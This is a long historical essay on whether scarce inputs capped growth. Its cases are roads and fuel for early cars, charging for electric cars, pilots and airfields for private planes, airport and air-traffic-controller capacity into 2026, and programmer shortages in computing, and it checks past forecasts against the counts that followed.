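
| Year | Motor vehicles | People per vehicle | Surfaced road (miles) | Vehicles per surfaced mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.46 million | 196 | 200,000 | 2 |
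| 1920 | 9.3 million | 11.4 | 370,000 | 25 |
| 1930 | 26.8 million | 4.6 | 690,000 | 39 |

Cars spread before surfaced roads did. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of vehicles grew twentyfold, while the length of surfaced road nearly doubled. Over the whole period, surfaced road per vehicle fell from almost half a mile to about 45 yards. Roads don't fit the ceiling formula well, because many cars can share a mile of road. A forecaster who treated *a*, the length of road needed per vehicle, as fixed would have been wrong by a factor of about 17 within twenty years.

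Even optimists underestimated how fast the number of cars would grow. The Daily British Whig (1916), a Canadian newspaper, expected nearly 6 million cars in America within three years.

One way around the bad roads was to change the car. European designers built cars low for stability in fast corners, but American firms built the highwheeler, a motorised farm wagon on tall wheels that cost as little as $250. Highwheelers could get over the ruts, but many vibrated so badly that their nuts shook loose. The Model T was a better solution. It weighed only 1,200 pounds, and its engine could pull it through mud that stopped heavier cars. In the formula, Ford lowered a, the amount of good road each car needed, when raising S would have taken decades and a great deal of public money.

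Good roads helped at the start. Hugill finds that the Model T caught on first in the north-eastern states, which were already building macadam networks, and New York's share of American registrations rose from 7.7 per cent in 1909 to 13.4 per cent in 1910. By 1920 that advantage had gone. South Dakota had one vehicle for every 5.3 people and Iowa one for every 5.5, while New York had one for every 15.4 and Massachusetts one for every 14. The comparison is imperfect because city people in the East had trams and trains and farmers in Iowa had neither, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were waiting for paved roads. The poorest southern states had the fewest cars per person, with one for every 31.5 people in Alabama, so income probably mattered more than road surface.

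Motorists then helped to pay for the roads. Most states spent registration fees on road improvement, so after 1905 motorists came to favour higher fees. The federal government joined in with the Federal Aid Road Act of 1916, though its first appropriation, $75 million for the whole country, was smaller than the $100 million in bonds that New York State had already approved. The Federal Highway Act of 1921 concentrated federal money on a connected network of main roads. Oregon introduced the first state petrol tax in 1919, and within ten years every state had one. After that, each additional car and mile driven brought in money for roads, so the growth in driving helped to increase the supply of roads, which had been scarce.

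In the winter of 1917 the army began driving its trucks to the Atlantic ports under their own power, and in spring the light macadam roads broke up under them. Roads that had cost $10,000 a mile to build needed another $32,000 a mile in repairs. But engineers found that concrete eight or nine inches thick near Detroit had survived some of the heaviest traffic in the country, and states adopted it widely in the early 1920s. Concrete was available before the macadam roads failed, and California had used it on about a third of its improved roads by 1914.

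The road limit also counts as **removed**. Bad roads made the best European cars close to useless outside the cities, and for a few years they shaped what American factories built. Car ownership still spread well beyond the paved districts. The limit took 17 years to remove, counting from the complaint of 1903 to 1920, when 31 per cent of American farms had a car. The roads themselves took longer to improve, but by 1920 they were no longer holding back the spread of cars. Rich enthusiasts had moved on even sooner. By 1909 the magazine *Country Life in America* treated the car as a necessity and was turning to "air sailing", an early sign of the hope that private aircraft would follow the same path as the car.

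### Petrol came in cans

Fuel never held the car back in the same way during these years. Oil refiners had been making petrol for decades as a nearly worthless by-product of making lamp oil. Drugstores sold it, garages sold it in metal cans, and a driver going somewhere without a supply could carry a spare can. Paul R. Williams Project's *Discrediting the Auto* dates the first filling station, in St. Louis, to 1905. Filling stations made motoring more convenient and spread as the number of cars grew, but cars could spread without them.

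### Did electric cars fail for want of plugs?

Electric cars could not be refuelled from a can. In 1900, by the best available count, American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars, though these figures are rough because nobody kept standard production records. Critics rated the electrics the cleanest, quietest, most reliable and easiest to drive. But they could go only about 25 miles between charges, charging was slow and needed special stations, and they did badly on hills and rough roads. Petrol cars took the lead in 1903 and kept it.

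An August 1899 newspaper article, reproduced in the State Historical Society of Iowa's *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, had already forecast coin-operated plugs in city streets and power stations along country roads, so that electric cars could make journeys of any length. It also predicted that electric cars would replace every other kind of vehicle.

The lack of those plugs explains part of what happened, but probably not most of it. City garages did offer charging, according to *YesterWreck*, a history column in the trade magazine *FenderBender*. If plugs had been the only problem, electric cars should have kept the city market, where trips were short and streets were smooth. They had a following as fashionable town cars, but ended up a small minority in cities too.

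A network of charging stations would not have made up for the battery's short range, either. The first Glidden tour, in 1905, covered 870 miles in twelve days, or about 73 miles a day. An electric car with a range of 25 miles would have needed some 35 charges to finish, about three a day, even with stations in the right places. A petrol car could refill in minutes. Wells, drawing on the historian Gijs Mom, argues that this was the comparison that mattered, because buyers wanted cars for touring and adventure. City taxis and delivery vans, which suited electric vehicles better, became a smaller part of the market.

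Steam cars complicate the idea that electric cars lost because they lacked places to charge. Steam cars needed no plugs and lost too, though early ones needed a trained driver and had to take on pure water every 20 or 30 miles. Both types could travel only a short distance between stops. Once petrol cars were cheap, with Ford selling them by the hundred thousand, an electric car had to be much better to justify its price. The electric starter then made petrol cars easier to start, which removed one of the electric car's remaining advantages.

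One could reasonably argue that more places to charge might have led more people to buy electric cars, which would have given firms more reason to improve batteries. Petrol cars benefited from their own success in this way. It is impossible to know how far this process would have gone, but electric cars already had a 25-mile range and charged slowly in 1900, before anyone had decided not to build a charging network.

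The charging limit **held**, though the shortage of plugs was only one reason electrics stayed in town. Someone who predicted in 1900 that electrics would remain town cars until they could charge quickly along country roads would have been right for about a century, but the same prediction about cars in general would have been wrong within a few years, as with steam engines and ploughing. The 1899 article described a workable remedy, but installing it would have earned little while rival cars could run on fuel from the drugstore.

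## Did aviation run out of pilots and airfields?

Americans who had seen cars spread across the country in twenty years expected private planes to do the same. Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher at the Curtis Publishing Company, had correctly predicted mergers and failures among car makers in the 1910s. Around 1930 he spent six months flying some 20,000 miles to study aviation. According to Time magazine, he forecast 250,000 private planes in ten years and a million in fifteen, and called this conclusion conservative.

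Wartime forecasts were lower but still large. In October 1943 William Burden, an official at the US Department of Commerce, predicted 500,000 planes within a decade (Ashburton Guardian, *Future of Aviation*, 1943). Farr (1945), a science writer, collected guesses ranging from 20,000 to 450,400 private planes within five or ten years of the war's end in *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?*, an American Historical Association discussion pamphlet for soldiers.

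*The post-war bubble* (Parks, 2013) describes how forecasters arrived at such numbers. A magazine survey found 300,000 well-off urban families who listed a plane as the first or second thing they planned to buy, and adding 100,000 rural families brought the total to 400,000. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, then the government's aviation regulator, forecast the same total for 1955. These forecasts were based on what people could afford and said they wanted, while other writers looked at the obstacles.

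### Skill, weather, fields and money

Farr thought private flying depended on a safe plane that ordinary people could fly, buyers who could afford it, landing fields in towns, and a practical use for the plane. He considered practical use the most important, because a plane could take its owner from St. Louis to Buffalo but could not take the children to school.

Trained pilots were already plentiful, but airfields were much scarcer. Nearly 300,000 Americans had learned to fly in the military, and another 75,000 held civilian licences but owned no plane. Private planes could use only 3,000 airports, many of them badly placed or crowded with airliners, and Farr counted 16,752 communities that ought to have an airfield. A small one cost between $25,000 and $500,000. Building one for each community would have cost about $419 million even at the lowest price, and he did not expect these fields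 to pay for themselves at first.

Edward Warner, a government adviser on aeronautics, was more worried about weather and navigation. In 1942 the Harvard Crimson quoted him as saying it would be a long time before 20,000 commuters could fly into the airports around Manhattan within 45 minutes every morning. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each commuter flew alone, about 444 planes would arrive every minute, and New York would need as many runways if each could take one landing a minute.

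### The plane that would not spin

To turn an ordinary plane, the pilot banks the wings with a stick or wheel and swings the nose with the rudder pedals, and must keep the two in balance. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. A stall with the rudder out of balance can become a spin, which is usually fatal close to the ground.

Around 1931, Fred Weick, an engineer at the government's aeronautics laboratory at Langley Field, and some colleagues began working in their spare time on a plane that did not demand this skill. *Development of the ERCOUPE … An Airplane for Simplified Private Flying* (Weick 1941) describes the result, the Ercoupe. Weick linked the rudder to the flaps that bank the wings, so that the control wheel moved both and the plane needed no rudder pedals. He also limited how far the pilot could raise the tail surface that lifts the nose, so that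 the plane would not stall and spin. He put the third landing wheel under the nose instead of the tail, which kept the plane from tipping onto its propeller when it landed. The pilot steered this nose wheel with the control wheel, so taxiing was almost like driving a car (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *ERCO Ercoupe*).

The government certified the plane as incapable of spinning and created a new kind of licence for pilots who had never used rudder pedals. Students commonly flew alone after three or four hours of instruction, according to HistoryNet. In his autobiography, Weick tells of a Mrs Freed, who had never flown a plane and took off alone by accident. She landed on her second attempt. The propeller was bent, and she had bitten her lip.

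A similar remedy had got car owners driving. Macy's, the New York department store, began showing the Ercoupe airplane in October 1945. It cost less than $3,000, and the makers received more than 6,000 orders in the first year. By mid-1946 the factory was building 34 a day.

### Five pilots for every plane

The boom in personal aircraft lasted about a year. American factories built 33,254 in 1946, 15,515 in 1947 and about 3,500 in 1949. The Ercoupe's makers sold their remaining stock to another company in 1947, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall of the Plane “Anyone Could Fly”* puts total Ercoupe production at 5,140.

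Private flying recovered later but never came close to the forecasts. *The U.S. Aviation System to the Year 2000* (Ausrotas 1982), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report for NASA, counts 77,000 active aircraft outside the airlines and the military in 1960 and 208,000 in 1980. Its own forecast also proved too high.

| Forecast | Planes expected | Nearest available count |
|---|---|---|
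| Parlin, about 1930 | 1,000,000 by about 1945 | 81,000 civil aircraft at the end of 1946 |
| Burden, 1943 | 500,000 by 1953 | Under 90,000 civil aircraft at the end of 1949 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, mid-1940s | 400,000 by 1955 | 77,000 aircraft outside the airlines in 1960 |
| Ausrotas, 1982 | 430,000 by 2000 | About 200,000 light planes in 1996 |

The dates and definitions do not match exactly, but each forecast was at least twice the count. The actual figure fell within the range Farr reported, but that range was too wide to be much use in planning a factory or an airfield.

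A shortage of skill can't explain this. At the start of 1947, more than 400,000 Americans held pilot's licences, about five for every civil aircraft, so most people who already knew how to fly did not buy a plane. Ease of flying didn't matter much to buyers either. The Ercoupe, which was designed to be easy to fly, made up about one in eight of the personal planes built in 1946, while the Piper Cub, a conventional prewar design, accounted for more than a fifth of all civil aircraft by the end of 1949.

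The Ercoupe may not have been a complete test, because it removed only part of the skill needed to fly. Professional pilots warned that an inexperienced owner could still die by descending badly or flying too slowly, and some disliked the simplified controls so much that the makers later offered rudder pedals as an option. The simplified controls also didn't help a pilot who couldn't see the ground. But this objection applies to people who had not yet learned to fly, so it doesn't explain why the market collapsed among people who already could.

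Cost is a better explanation. Farr estimated that flying a $2,000 plane 100 hours a year cost $1,000 annually, or $9,000 over seven years including the purchase price. That was nearly $13 per flying hour, and $9,000 would have bought and run three or four good cars in succession. A 1946 Gallup poll found that Americans wanted a new car more than anything else, even a house. Parks also mentions layoffs in the war industries and young families' other expenses.

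Private planes were also not much use for long journeys, because airlines were cheaper and faster. In 1944 the writer Wesley Price described flying a light plane from New York to New Orleans and back with a passenger. Bad weather delayed them, and the trip took nine days and cost nearly $500. An airline would have taken them both there and back in under two days for about $300. Because cars were better for short trips and airliners for long ones, private planes were left to enthusiasts, some businesses, and people in places that neither served well.

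The pilot-skill limit on private flying counts as **never binding**. The landing-field limit does too, but with less confidence, because a plane with few places to land is less useful, so the shortage of fields may itself have reduced demand. The regulator made the shortage worse by opposing simple landing strips beside highways. But the number of airports of all kinds grew from about 7,000 in 1960 to 15,000 in 1980, and there was still only about one private or business plane for every thousand Americans. In the late 1940s, factories had unsold planes rather than customers waiting for somewhere to land. Warner was right about the commuters, but too few people wanted to commute by air to test the reason he gave.

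### Was the airliner too efficient?

The same 1942 article in the Crimson said that the plane's "unparalleled efficiency" would limit commercial aviation, because one plane could cover so many miles in a year that airlines would need very few. Warner calculated that even a huge expansion of routes would occupy only 5 per cent of the wartime aircraft industry.

The article was about jobs in aircraft factories. It was a fairly good forecast of how many planes airlines would need, as American airlines had about 2,100 aircraft in 1960 and 3,669 in 1979. It would have been a bad forecast of air travel, because domestic passenger-miles (one passenger flying one mile) rose from 5.9 billion in 1946 to 86.5 billion in 1968 (Kiernan, 1970, *A Survey and Assessment of Air Travel Forecasting*) and to 201 billion in 1980. Efficiency made travel cheaper, so people travelled more. After inflation, airlines'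 revenue for carrying a ton one mile fell by 39 per cent between 1960 and 1979. The claim gets no verdict because it is about a lack of demand for planes, not a scarce input.

Efficiency also explains why airlines could grow so much without an enormous number of pilots. The cockpit labour for each passenger-mile, *a* in the ceiling formula, is

a = c / (n × v × L)

where c is the number of people in the cockpit, n the number of seats, v the speed and L the share of seats filled. A DC-3 airliner of 1936 had 28 seats, flew at 180 miles an hour and needed two pilots. It therefore produced 2,520 seat-miles for each hour of a crew member's time. The first Boeing 747, in 1970, had up to 490 seats, flew at 640 miles an hour and needed three people in the cockpit, which gives about 104,500. With equally full planes, *a* fell by a factor of 41.

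Airlines also reduced cockpit crews. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Voice radio replaced the radio operator, better navigation instruments replaced the navigator and, from the 1980s, computers that monitored the engines replaced the flight engineer. Smaller crews raised output per crew member less than larger, faster aircraft did. Going from three people to two multiplies output per person by 1.5, whereas the 747 had 17.5 times as many seats as the DC-3 and flew 3.6 times as fast.

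Averages are a better guide than the 747, since most flights used other planes. Between 1960 and 1980, the average American domestic airliner grew from 65 seats to 141, and its speed rose from 235 to 405 miles an hour. The same share of seats was filled, so each hour of flying produced 3.7 times as many passenger-miles. Passenger-miles grew 6.6-fold, while flying hours grew by less than 80 per cent.

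Larger planes also reduced controllers' work per passenger, because guiding a plane to the runway takes about the same effort whether it holds 15 people or 50. The average domestic flight carried 15.5 passengers in 1960 and 53.3 in 1980. Computers began to take over some of the work. From 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, installed radar systems that labelled each plane on the screen with its identity and height. In 1973 its regional centres began to process flight plans and track planes automatically.

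Instrument landing systems dealt with part of the weather problem that Warner had raised. One radio beam shows the pilot whether the plane is left or right of the runway, and another shows whether it is too high or too low, so the pilot can descend through cloud. American airports had 191 of these systems in 1960 and 753 in 1979.

In August 1981 the government fired 12,500 of its 17,000 air traffic controllers for striking, which unintentionally tested how many it needed. Ausrotas credits automation with keeping the system running, but the FAA also had to restrict traffic at the 22 largest airports, and small planes faced severe limits. In 1982 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, expected the restrictions to last at least two more years.

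### Forty-six crowded airports

By then planners worried more about runways than about pilots. New York's airports had been congested since the 1960s. On one clear day in July 1968, 1,927 aircraft took off or landed there late, some by up to three hours, and the FAA set flight quotas at the busiest airports in New York, Chicago and Washington.

In early 1982 the FAA published a 20-year plan, which forecast that 46 airline airports would be severely congested by 2000, up from 8 in 1981. At such airports, the average takeoff or landing in peak hours would be 30 minutes late. The plan warned that the FAA might have to impose more quotas and that airlines would cancel some flights.

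*Aviation Growth Scenarios* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1982) pointed out that the forecast assumed rapid growth along existing patterns at existing airports, and then worked out what would happen if those patterns changed. In 1978 the 50 largest airports together handled only about 52 per cent of the flights they had room for. The five busiest were 20 per cent over their practical capacity, but more than half of the passengers who landed there were only changing planes. Airlines could move these connections elsewhere, and some had already begun to, including United, which was shifting flights from Chicago to St. Louis and Denver. Airlines could also use larger planes, and airports could charge more at peak times.

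The Office also distrusted the FAA's forecasts, since earlier ones had overestimated the agency's 1981 workload by 50 to 180 per cent. Kiernan had found that the FAA's forecasts in the 1960s were too low. In 1963 it forecast 47 billion domestic passenger-miles for 1968, and the actual figure was 81.6 billion. In both decades the FAA mostly extended recent trends, so it missed both the acceleration in growth and the later slowdown. Ausrotas also thought the FAA expected too many flights. He forecast about a quarter fewer and hoped that airlines and private pilots would get far better service than the plan implied.

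Air traffic in the United States about doubled between 1980 and 2000. A U.S. Senate hearing was told that 674 million people flew through American airports in 2000, compared with 273 million domestic passengers in 1980, and the doubling allows for the international passengers missing from the 1980 figure. But Nextgov's *FAA benchmarks airport capacity* (2001) reports that the FAA found only eight airports where 3 per cent or more of flights were over 15 minutes late. The forecast of 46 airports used a different test, an average delay of 30 minutes at peak times. An airport with delays that long would almost certainly have been on the FAA's list too, so the forecast was far too high.

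FlightGlobal's *Airlines brace for peak hour pricing as the FAA imposes runway rationing* reports that airport capacity rose by 1 per cent in the decade to 2001 while traffic grew by 37 per cent, so new runways were not the main reason for the growth. Spare room at less busy airports and times must have absorbed much of the extra traffic, as the Office of Technology Assessment had said it could. Delays at the worst airports were serious, especially at LaGuardia in New York.

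The limit that airports placed on air travel counts as **removed**. Planes queued and the FAA rationed landings, so the shortage was real, but travel still about doubled. Removing the limit took at most 18 years, from the FAA's 1982 plan to 2000. It still held at a handful of airports where many airlines wanted to land at the same time, including LaGuardia, where a forecast of rationing would have been right.

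### Pilots and controllers in 2026

The shortage airlines complain about most in 2026 is of air traffic controllers. John (2026), in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*, reports that the United States has 6 per cent fewer controllers than a decade ago and 10 per cent more flights. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* gives about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026 against a target of 12,563, with another 4,000 in training. Controllers are working increasing amounts of compulsory overtime.

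The United States has an ordinary shortage of trained air traffic controllers, and pay does not seem to be the cause. The median controller earned $148,080 in 2025. Applicants must be American citizens under 31, and only about 2 per cent of them qualify and finish the training, which government shutdowns and the pandemic interrupted for long periods. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, but recruits take two to three years to qualify, and the FAA says training capacity is still the main constraint.

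The size of the shortage depends heavily on *a*, though. AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* (2026) reports that the target a year earlier was 14,633. The FAA lowered it mainly by changing its estimate of how many controllers it must employ for each one it needs at work, to cover leave, training and other duties, from 2.14 to 1.87. That change would account for about nine tenths of the cut, and it more than halved the calculated shortage. The controllers' union disputes the new model and, according to Flying magazine, had no say in it.

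FAA records suggest that part of the problem is organisation. Controllers spent 4.7 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2008 and 4.0 hours in 2025, and local managers still draw up the rosters by hand. The FAA thinks scheduling software could raise this to more than five hours. If it did, 11,000 controllers could do the work of about 13,700 at current hours, which would be enough to meet the target. Traffic peaked in 2000 and is now 16 per cent lower, while the total number of controllers, including trainees, is only 3 per cent lower.

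Staff shortages and equipment failures do disrupt flights. One morning in September 2026, eight of Sydney Airport's 49 controllers were absent, and about a third of arriving flights were late. Chappell (2026) reports in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* that a contractor trying to fix a network problem accidentally halted departures across the United States.

Long-range forecasts of demand for pilots are as large as ever. *Boeing Forecasts Need For 674,000 New Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Boeing expects airlines worldwide to need that many new pilots by 2045, though Boeing sells planes and so has an interest in large forecasts. Current hiring is mixed. *Airline Pilot Hiring Up Nearly 40% At ATP* (Walsh, 2026) reports that airlines hired nearly 40 per cent more graduates from one large American flight school than a year before. But Halldale's *Why Pilot Shortage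 Doesn't Guarantee Job Offers* describes beginners who can't find jobs despite the forecasts.

Experienced pilots are harder to find than new ones. The US Air Force expects to train 1,500 pilots in 2026, yet its shortage of experienced pilots could last 20 years, according to Ryan (2026) in *Air Force*. China's pilot shortage was worst in 2018 and became a surplus within a few years, according to Huxiu's *中国民航飞行员二十年供需周期* (2026), a history of the Chinese pilot market. Flight schools expanded, the pandemic then cut air travel, and many new graduates had no planes to fly. By 2025 the schools had cut their intake to under a third of the 2019 figure, and the author expects another shortage as older captains retire.

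## Did computing run out of programmers?

A computer needs a program to do anything useful, and in the early 1950s few people knew how to write one. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger 2003) describes how programmers had to fit their instructions into tiny memories. On some machines they also worked out where on a spinning drum to store each instruction, so that it would pass under the reading head just when the computer needed it.

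Speakers at a 1954 conference in Detroit were already warning of a shortage. They assumed that programmers should be mathematicians, and the country had only about 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates for 2,000 to 4,000 computing jobs, according to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*. By 1961 personnel researchers had found that people with mathematics degrees were not significantly better at programming. As with AT&T's operators, part of the scarcity came from employers' assumptions about who could do the job.

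### The warnings and the counts

The United States had about 100 computers in the early 1950s and 22,500 by 1965, according to TIME. In 1967 a widely quoted study by a federation of computing societies found that the country had 100,000 programmers and immediately needed at least 50,000 more. Fortune reported that programmers' pay had risen so fast that programming was probably the best-paid technical job in the country, and that some companies couldn't find experienced people at any price. Computing firms in New York gave work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release.

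The extra 50,000 programmers arrived quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put the number of programmers at 176,500 in 1970. *Enumerating full-time programmers* gives 180,000 for 1973, well below earlier reported figures, and advises colleges to ask whether their many programming courses were worth running.

The BLS's own outlook was less alarming than Fortune's. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974), in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, expected 250,000 programmers and 165,000 systems analysts, the people who work out what a program should do, by 1980. After interviewing computer makers and users, they reasoned that packaged programs, easier languages and terminals would slow job growth, so they did not hold labour per computer constant. They were right about the tools, but their total was too low. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, counts 584,000 programmers, analysts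 and other computer specialists in 1980, about 40 per cent more than the forecast. Cheaper machines had brought in industries that could not afford computers before.

In the early 1980s the forecasts grew more ambitious. Capers Jones, who studied programmers' productivity, forecast about 3 million American programmers by 2000. Barry Boehm, an engineer known for his models of software costs, argued that the software backlog, the programs that organisations wanted but nobody had time to write, was holding back productivity in other industries.

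Another round of warnings came in 1997. The Commerce Department announced a shortage after comparing a need for 95,000 new computing workers a year with the 24,553 students who had earned computing degrees in 1994. A Stanford University team that studied the software industry estimated that the country had 2 million software professionals and said the shortage would get "much worse". According to Stanford News' *Software labor shortage could hit low-tech employers, public sector hardest*, the team thought that employers would still be short of workers even if colleges tripled their output of computing graduates, and that better tools would make little difference for ten years.

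Checking these forecasts takes care because the job titles kept changing. *How many programmers are there?* notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised its categories in 1983 and again in 2000. In the BLS series *Employed full time*, the number of programmers falls from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Yet *The New IT Worker Shortage* (Chabrow, 2008) counts a record 3.76 million information technology (IT) jobs in 2007, because by then many people who wrote software had other titles. Trade associations could use much broader definitions. *Debating the Shortage of IT Workers* (i4cp, 2000) shows that one industry forecast in 2000 used an "IT workforce" of 10 million, far more than Chabrow's total for 2007.

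The table uses the closest match available. The counts for 2000 come from the BLS's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The growth figures in the last row come from Beckhusen's *Occupations in Information Technology* (2016), which converted the old census categories to a single modern definition. The Commerce figure excludes recruits who would only replace people leaving.

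| Forecast | What it said | Nearest matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Computing societies, 1967 | 150,000 programmers needed at once | 176,500 in 1970 |
| BLS, 1974 | 415,000 programmers and analysts by 1980 | 584,000 |
| Jones, 1983 | 3 million programmers by 2000 | 1.2 million programmers and software engineers, or 1.6 million with analysts |
| Commerce Department, 1997 | About 75,000 more jobs a year from 1994 to 2005 | All IT workers: 190,000 more a year in the 1990s, then 60,000 more a year to 2010 |

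Jones's figure is close only if it counts all 2.9 million people in computer and mathematical jobs, including half a million who provided technical support to users.

The number of computers grew much faster than the number of IT workers. About 165,000 computers were installed in the United States by the start of the 1970s, and Beckhusen counts 450,000 IT workers in 1970, or 2.7 for each machine. In 1990 manufacturers sold nearly 20 million personal computers, and the country had 1.5 million IT workers. Many of those machines probably went abroad, but even if Americans bought only half of them, supporting that one year's purchases at the 1970 ratio would have taken 27 million IT workers, more than a fifth of the labour force. A forecaster who had held *a* constant in 1970 would have found a ceiling as alarming as Orbach's.

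### A shortage without a crisis

Kent Curtis of the National Science Foundation examined the same shortage in about 1982 and did not share the alarm. In *Computer Manpower* he accepted that programmers were scarce and would stay scarce for years. Starting salaries were climbing, few computer professionals were out of work, and some people had doubled their pay by changing jobs. But the number of computing degrees was growing faster than in any other field, and employers were hiring graduates from every discipline and retraining them. Curtis thought the only real effect of the shortage was somewhat inflated pay, which was drawing people in, as economists would expect.

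Curtis made an exception for universities. A bank could retrain a chemist, but universities wanted computer scientists with doctorates, and there were very few. In a survey of engineering schools, 80 per cent had responded to the flood of students by giving their staff more teaching, half had cut the number of courses, and 35 per cent said their staff had less opportunity for research. These changes made university jobs less attractive, which made the shortage worse. Curtis suggested letting people with master's degrees teach many of the undergraduate courses, since business schools managed with about one new doctorate for every 200 bachelor's degrees. Without a change like this, he did not see how universities could fill their permanent posts in less than a generation.

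The faculty shortage took about ten years to ease. *The Demand for Human Resources and Skills in the 1990s* (Nichols 1993), written by an IBM manager for a 1991 workshop, predicted no shortage through the mid-1990s, although some posts were still empty. The shortage eased partly because students had lost interest in computing. The number of computing degrees fell by more than 40 per cent between 1986 and 1994, which reduced the need for faculty. Curtis's view of industry has held up better than his view of universities.

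### Fewer hours for each use

The first way to save programmers' time was better languages. FORTRAN, for scientific work, and COBOL, for business, let people write something closer to algebra or English, which another program then translated into machine code. Ensmenger writes that these languages were meant to remove the need for skilled programmers altogether. FORTRAN and COBOL removed a lot of tedium and many small errors. But Willis Ware, a computing analyst, estimated in 1965 that at least half the hours on a project went into defining and analysing the problem. If so, even a language that cut coding time to nothing could at best halve *a*, the programming labour needed for each use.

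Packaged software cut *a* much further, because a company could write a program once and sell it many times. If writing the program takes F hours, N customers share it, and each needs m hours to adapt it, then

a = F/N + m

Suppose F is 13,000 hours and m is 100. A program written for one customer then takes 13,100 hours of programming, but if 26 customers share it, it takes only 600 per customer. As the number of customers N grows, the average *a* approaches m, which is practically zero for someone who buys a word processor. The number 26 comes from The Press' *Want to be a programmer?* (1983), which quotes the president of the New Zealand Computer Society on a package that 26 local authorities shared. He also mentioned 38 programming aids on the market and told young people to think twice about the career. In the early 1970s, most American computer makers had seen only limited demand for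 packages, because their customers thought their own needs were too specialised.

People who wanted answers from a computer also began to get them without a programmer. Early terminals were a step toward this, since they let airline ticket agents enter bookings themselves instead of sending them to keypunch operators. According to Nichols, the backlog then led scientists and engineers to bypass their companies' computing departments. If the department could not deliver a program soon enough, they bought minicomputers, and later personal computers, and found their own software.

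The spreadsheet was probably the most useful of these tools. An accountant types figures and formulas into a grid, and the program recalculates every total when one figure changes. Building a budget this way is a kind of programming, but the accountant does it in an afternoon without a programmer.

James Martin, a writer on computing, predicted this. Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes the preface to Martin's 1982 book of the same name, which argued that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them. Martin saw the same shortage as the people raising the alarm, but he expected the need for programmers to change.

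Some of the labour had only moved to other people, as it did when telephone callers began to dial. Nichols cites an estimate that every 25 networked personal computers needed one person to install, upgrade and troubleshoot them. That person was often an undertrained member of the department who did this alongside their main job, and nobody counted the time as computing work. So *a* fell less than the official job counts imply, though it still fell a great deal.

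Fourth-generation languages were a middle way between programming and doing without it, and in the 1980s people expected from them some of what they now expect from AI-written code. Their users state the result they want, such as March sales by region, and the software works out the steps. In a 1982 experiment, Elie Harel and Ephraim McLean compared one with COBOL and found that it took about 60 per cent fewer hours. At that rate, one programmer could do the work of two and a half. But if the saving applies only to writing code, and Ware was right that writing is half the job, a 100-hour project shrinks to 70 hours, not 40.

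### Where the programmers came from

Employers trained many of the early programmers themselves. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for an American air-defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961, and then had trouble keeping them. Private programming schools opened in the mid-1960s. Some required little more than a high-school diploma, a minimum age of 18 and the fee. By 1968 a group that studied computer personnel was complaining of large numbers of badly prepared recruits.

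In 1997 the Commerce Department overlooked this route into computing from other fields. The General Accounting Office's *Information Technology* (1998), a review for members of Congress, reports that only about 25 per cent of people in computing jobs in 1993 had a computing degree. The rest had studied other subjects, including business, engineering and psychology. By comparing 24,553 degrees with 95,000 recruits, the department had in effect assumed that every job needed a computing graduate. If only a quarter of jobs did, 24,553 graduates would have been enough for about 98,000 recruits. The close match is partly luck, since not all graduates went into computing and the mix of new recruits may have differed from that of existing staff. But the department made the same error as in the Daimler story, which assumes a chauffeur for every car.

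Employers also looked abroad for workers. According to *Report Blasts 'Worker Shortage' Claims* (1998), the industry made the shortage studies its main argument for raising the annual limit of 65,000 visas for skilled foreign workers, and Congress raised it later that year. Even if all 65,000 visas had gone to computing workers, those workers would have filled only about two thirds of the yearly vacancies that the Commerce Department forecast.

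Companies could also send the work to other countries. The National Research Council's *Demand Crosscurrents* (1993) records that a Shell Oil manager at the 1991 workshop described keeping design work in the United States and giving the rest to graduates in India and Manila. By 1997 India had more than 200,000 programmers. The Stanford team thought no other country would become a major source of software for at least ten years. In 2003, however, Ensmenger listed the loss of programming jobs to India and Pakistan among Americans' recent worries.

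### Why did the shortage keep coming back?

One reason is that each remedy made software cheaper, and cheaper software made more of it worth writing. Suppose that the use of software, Q, rises by e per cent when its price falls by 1 per cent, and that the price depends only on programmers' hours. Total programming labour, L, is then

L = aQ, which is proportional to a^(1 − e)

Harel and McLean's saving lowers *a* to 0.4 of its old value. The country then needs 37 per cent less programming labour if *e* = 0.5, but 58 per cent more if *e* = 1.5. Nobody knows the true value of *e* for these decades, but employment kept growing while the tools improved, which fits a value above 1. Falling hardware prices also increased demand for programmers, because cheaper computers meant more machines to run programs on. By Nichols's figures, the cost of a given amount of computing power fell about a hundredfold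 between 1980 and 1990.

Ensmenger and Aspray find that employers worried less about the number of programmers than about a lack of experienced, capable ones, and had trouble saying who qualified. One much-quoted study reported that the best programmers wrote code 26 times as efficient as their average colleagues'. It covered only twelve people, but it encouraged companies to want only exceptional staff. Most programmers can't be exceptional, so a shortage defined this way would persist however many people were trained.

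Vacancies from ordinary turnover can also look like a shortage. Around a quarter of programmers changed jobs each year in the 1960s. In a workforce of 100,000, that opens 25,000 posts a year, and if each takes three months to fill, 6,250 are empty at any moment even when there are enough programmers to fill them all. The industry's estimate of 190,000 unfilled jobs in 1996 may have included many such posts. The estimate was also weak because the trade association behind it surveyed 2,000 companies and received 271 replies.

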